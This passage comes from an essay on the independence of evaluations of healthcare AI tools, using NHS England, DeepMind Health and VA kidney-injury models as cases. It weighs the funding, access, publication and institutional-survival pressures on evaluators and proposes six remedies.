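A funder can mislead the public without anybody cheating. Suppose a health service pays for ten small pilots of a tool that saves no time, and chance varies each pilot's result with a standard deviation of 10 per cent. On average, the best of the ten will show an apparent time saving of about 15 per cent. If the press office publicises only that one, readers will wrongly conclude that the tool saves time. NHS England's announcement cites several successful pilots without saying how many were run.

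Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two critics of weak medical evidence, looked for the studies behind the announcement. In Trust the Evidence's *Miracles happen*, they report finding no public account of how anyone measured the 29 per cent, whether the practice had changed its staffing or whether the improvement lasted. They also could not find the modelling behind the £41 billion. Their tone is sarcastic. Their unsuccessful search does not prove that no evaluation exists, but if there is one, NHS England could easily publish it.

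Financial ties can also be indirect. An NHS support unit with 70 clients provided the health economics for the Edinburgh evaluation of the NHS AI Lab. Computer Weekly lists NHS England, which co-founded the Lab, among those clients. I see no sign that this softened the findings, since the evaluators openly criticised the Lab's lack of baselines.

### Access to data and sites

A host institution decides which records an evaluator can see, on which computers and for how long. It can allow an independent check and still give the evaluator much less access than the developer had.

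In 2019, DeepMind and the VA published a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. It learned from the records of 703,782 VA patients and could predict 55.8 per cent of episodes in hospital, according to the review *Artificial intelligence for precision nephrology*. DeepMind analysed a de-identified copy of the data on its own computers.

Jie Cao and colleagues at the University of Michigan later wanted to know how well such a model would work on other patients. DeepMind's model was not public, so they built their own. The VA's secure platform, where they worked, lacked the graphics processors needed to train DeepMind's main type of neural network efficiently. They therefore used a simpler method that DeepMind had also tried, left out billing codes, and covered only the first seven days of each hospital stay.

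The Michigan team's model had an AUC of 0.82 for predicting any kidney injury in VA patients, while DeepMind had reported 0.89 for its own version of the simpler method. DeepMind's figure may have been too optimistic, or the Michigan team's model may have been worse because the team had less data and computing power. The study cannot show which explanation is right. Keeping records in a secure environment protects patients, but evaluators then need enough computing power inside it to repeat what the developer did.

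Access can also end suddenly, as it did for the Foresight team when NHS England paused their project. Evaluators who expect to ask the same host for more data next year have a reason to stay on good terms with it. Evaluators depend on individual hospitals too. Suppliers led the projects in the NHS's AI Award, and evaluators could do little when hospitals lost interest.

### Permission to publish

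The classic case of a blocked result is a study of the thyroid drug Synthroid that Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, finished in 1990. The drug's maker paid for the study, and Dong found that three cheaper products worked as well. Her contract required the company's written consent to publish, and the company spent years attacking the study. In January 1995, shortly before a medical journal was due to print the paper, Dong withdrew it because the company had threatened legal action and the university would not defend her. The paper appeared in 1997.

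Public bodies can delay a result more quietly by asking for another round of comments or waiting until after an election. In 2016 Stephen Sedley, a retired appeal court judge, led an inquiry into delays in publishing research that the British government had commissioned. He found that many departments had no complete record of what they had commissioned, so nobody could tell how much of it was unpublished. When NHS England becomes part of the health department, its AI evaluations will become government research of this kind.

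A host can also publish a result but leave out information that buyers need. For example, NHS England's review of the AI Award did not name the products.

### Survival

DeepMind Health, the unit behind the Streams app, set up a panel of outside reviewers when it launched in 2016. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) says that its members signed no non-disclosure agreements and could commission outside experts at the company's expense. The company required only that they publish an annual report.

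The reviewers used this freedom to commission a legal opinion and a security audit, publish the minor vulnerabilities the audit found, and complain two years running that DeepMind had not explained its relationship with Google. DeepMind kept some control, since one of its executives had the final say on new reviewers. It also asked for five working days' notice before the reviewers published anything outside the annual report.

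In June 2018 the panel asked how far DeepMind Health could resist if Alphabet, which owns both DeepMind and Google, told it to break a promise. The panel recommended finding ways to keep public commitments in force despite a change of leadership or a decision by the owners. In *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, King (2018) wrote that the reviewers' "robust challenges make us better".

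Five months later, *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) announced that the Streams team would join Google. It promised to honour commitments to NHS partners but did not mention the panel. Research Professional News reported that the move ended the panel. DeepMind told journalists that a structure designed for a British unit was unlikely to suit a global one. If so, that was a reason to design a new panel rather than go without one. The reviewers had just drawn up 12 principles for judging the company every year, but only the 2018 report used them.

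This panel oversaw a company and mostly examined the company's conduct, not its effect on patients. But an evaluation unit inside a health system would be just as vulnerable if the health system paid for it and could dissolve it, even if the unit, like the panel, could say what it liked.

Public institutions disappear too. In March 2025, the British government announced that it would abolish NHS England. *Scrapping NHS England won’t cure the health service’s ills* (Dayan, 2025) calls this the biggest restructure in the health service for over a decade. Wes Streeting, then health secretary, argued that NHS England had failed and duplicated the health department's work, according to Health Tech World's *Reorganisation, consolidation, and cuts*. Neither reason involved AI, so evaluators could hardly have protected themselves by doing better work.

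Digital Health News' *DHSC slashes investment in NHS AI Lab by £111m* reports that the Lab's funding had been cut before that, and notes that officials had promised from the outset to evaluate its projects. The Edinburgh team's final report was due in April 2025, a month after the government announced the abolition. The Usher Institute expects the evaluation to inform the next phase of NHS AI strategy. It may, but many of the people who commissioned it will have moved or left by then. The abolition's effect on evaluations now under way is not yet clear, because the Health Bill has not passed.

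Vishal Patel and colleagues reported in JAMA Internal Medicine that, between late February and mid-August 2025, the US National Institutes of Health ended grants supporting 383 clinical trials, about one in 30 of those it funded. More than 74,000 people had enrolled in them. ProPublica reported the same year that staffing cuts and a hiring freeze had disrupted cancer trials at VA hospitals. When a trial stops early, its patients have already been exposed to any risks, and there may be too few of them for researchers to answer the question they were studying.

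The VA's Office of Inspector General began reviewing AI chat tools on 14 October 2025, but six days later a government shutdown sent the team home for more than three weeks. VA hospitals stayed open because Congress funds most of their care a year in advance, so clinicians could keep using the tools while the review was paused.

### One population and one record system

An evaluator with secure funding and full freedom to publish can still get results that hold only for the host institution's patients. About 94 per cent of the patients whose data DeepMind used to build its kidney model were men. The Michigan team's VA data covered 278,813 patients at 118 hospitals, but only 94 women in it developed severe kidney injury.

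The University of Michigan's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works* describes testing the team's VA-trained model at the university's own hospital, where half the patients were women. The model did well there overall, with an AUC of 0.85 for any kidney injury. But for moderate or worse injury, the AUC fell from 0.77 at the VA to 0.66 in Michigan. An evaluator who looked only at the headline measure, or only at the VA, would have missed this drop.

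The team then continued training the model on some of the Michigan patients and tested it again in both places. These are the AUCs for severe injury.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| VA, original model | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Michigan, original model | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| VA, updated model | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Michigan, updated model | 0.86 | 0.89 |

The update fixed most of the problem in Michigan but none of it at the VA. The model still worked well when the researchers tested it on the Michigan women who most resembled the women at the VA in age, race and existing illness. The researchers suspect that the VA treats women differently from men in some way that affects the records.

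Fierce Biotech's *'Troubling' study finds Google's kidney disease-predicting AI performs worse in women* reports that the update made the VA gap worse. The gap widened from about 13 points to 14, but there were so few severe cases among women that the change could easily be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that adding women from elsewhere didn't close the gap. The article also attributes the results to DeepMind's AI, but the Michigan team had tested its own reconstruction. The VA said at the time that it was still studying various approaches, and the model was not in widespread use.

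Record systems can mislead in a similar way. One of the strongest predictors in DeepMind's model was a billing code for kidney cancer. The Michigan researchers think this may be because the code often means that surgeons are about to remove a kidney, after which kidney function drops. If so, the model was partly predicting the surgeons' plans. The model couldn't use that clue at a hospital that enters the code after the operation. The VA has since moved to newer codes and is now replacing the whole record system.

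Models don't always perform worse at a new site. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model for acute kidney injury*, tested a kidney model across six American health systems and concluded that performance was likely to drop between sites. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2020), in *Internal and External Validation of a Machine Learning Risk Score*, found that a model built at a single centre worked about as well in other health systems. Results from the first hospital alone could not have shown whether either model would perform as well elsewhere.

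### What one host does well

Depending on one institution has advantages. The Michigan team could study 118 VA hospitals together because they shared a record system. If those hospitals had belonged to 118 owners, the researchers would have spent years negotiating access and matching up laboratory codes. The VA's hospitals also differ from each other more than one might expect. The model's AUC ranged from 0.62 at one hospital to 0.98 at another, though some of that spread probably reflects small numbers of cases.

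A single host can also act on what it learns. The VA's patient safety centre and its AI teams began talking to each other after the inspector general's first warning, months before the full review came out. An evaluator who publishes in a journal depends on someone in charge reading the paper. A host that runs repeated evaluations can also keep experienced staff. The VA's diuretic trial had to build its own call centre and learn how to customise the record system, and a permanent team would not have to relearn how to do either for the next trial.

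The inspector general's review is the best evidence that people inside government can publish findings that are unwelcome to their colleagues. The inspector general can do this partly because Congress gave the office a separate budget and a legal right to VA records, and had it report to Congress as well as to the department.

Those protections have limits. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the VA's inspector general, Michael Missal, and more than a dozen other inspectors general. A federal judge ruled in September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general. The office still published its criticism of the chat tools the following year, but it is harder to know whether the dismissal has made inspectors more cautious on other subjects. The office also conducts inspections rather than trials, so it could show that the VA was not tracking harm from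 the chat tools but could not measure that harm.

### Six remedies

Under **separate funding**, the buyer would no longer pay the evaluator. In England the obvious alternative is the NIHR, which funds the EDITH trial, but its money comes from the health department. Once NHS England merges into that department, the buyer and the main funder of evaluations will answer to the same minister. A research council or a charity would be more independent of the department. Alternatively, an outside body could fund evaluations from a levy on purchases. A levy of one per cent on the £10 billion programme would raise £100 million, enough for several trials on EDITH's scale.

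If the funder pays the whole sum into a trust at the start, a later government can't easily take it back. But the money is then hard to move if the NHS soon abandons the tool it was set aside for. Separate funding also doesn't secure access to patients, and even an evaluator with £10 million can't run a trial without them.

Guaranteed access would give evaluators a contractual right to the records, the sites and the exact version of the software for the length of the study, including follow-up. It should also cover computing power, or evaluators may end up in the Michigan team's position. The host would have to provide staff time and equipment, and would take on legal risk because it remains responsible for the data. It must be able to cut off access after a privacy breach, but an outside party should then decide whether the breach was serious enough to justify doing so. Otherwise, a host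 could use a minor breach to stop an unwelcome study. The guarantee should also bind any successor organisation, though staff there may still be too busy after a merger to help evaluators.

The easiest remedy is to register the protocol in advance. Evaluators publish their chosen outcomes and planned analysis before they see any data, so nobody can later drop the measures that came out badly. But the registered measures may still be the wrong ones. TORTUS, whose note-taking software the Great Ormond Street team tested, describes an emergency department study with 24 clinicians and three pre-registered measures, all about how many patients clinicians saw or how quickly they worked. NHS England's London office paid for the study, and TORTUS supplied the software free. Even if the registration was impeccable, the study could still provide little evidence about whether the notes were safe. A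 safety evaluator should have the protocol reviewed by someone who neither sells nor buys the product, and should leave room to report harms that nobody predicted.

A right to publish should give the host notice but no veto. DeepMind's five working days seem about right for correcting factual errors. A longer delay is reasonable if the report describes a security flaw that criminals could use before the developer fixes it, as long as the contract sets a final date. Some companies will refuse these terms, which will leave the host with fewer products to choose from. The right also doesn't stop evaluators from censoring themselves because they want the next contract. Nor does it guarantee that they keep their platform, since the DeepMind panel lost its own without anyone breaching its right to publish.

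Making participation a condition of purchase would deal with companies that avoid independent tests, as 17 of 25 did in the London eye-screening study. Small companies may struggle with the cost of taking part, so the NHS might have to pay for installation. Rejected bidders may also sue, as some did over the chest-scan contracts. The condition works best where the NHS can choose between several similar products. It is less convincing with Microsoft, whose Copilot assistant NHS England is giving to more than 500,000 staff, because few hospitals would switch off such widely used software over a supplier's slow cooperation with an evaluator. The condition also makes evaluators more dependent on the NHS in one respect, because officials could waive the test for a product they have already promised to the public.

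Replication in a second health system is the only one of the six that addresses dependence on a single population. It also offers some protection against political change, because a British reorganisation or an American budget cut is unlikely to stop both studies. The NHS and the VHA would make a useful pair, since the NHS treats women and children, who are mostly missing from the VHA's patient population.

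This remedy also requires the most patients. In the earlier example based on Penda's clinics, evaluators needed about 52,000 patients to detect a rise in treatment failures from 2.0 to 2.5 per cent. To find out whether the tool's effect differs by the same 0.5 percentage points between two health systems, they would need about four times as many, or 208,000. The developer might well have replaced the model by the time they had enrolled that many patients.

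A cheaper approach is for the second system to start by running the same version of the software on records of its own past cases, as the Michigan team did with its reconstructed model, and looking for groups of patients on whom the software performs much worse. That can take months instead of years and puts nobody at risk. But a tool that could seriously injure patients would still need a trial in the second system before it spread, because clinicians there may respond differently to the output.
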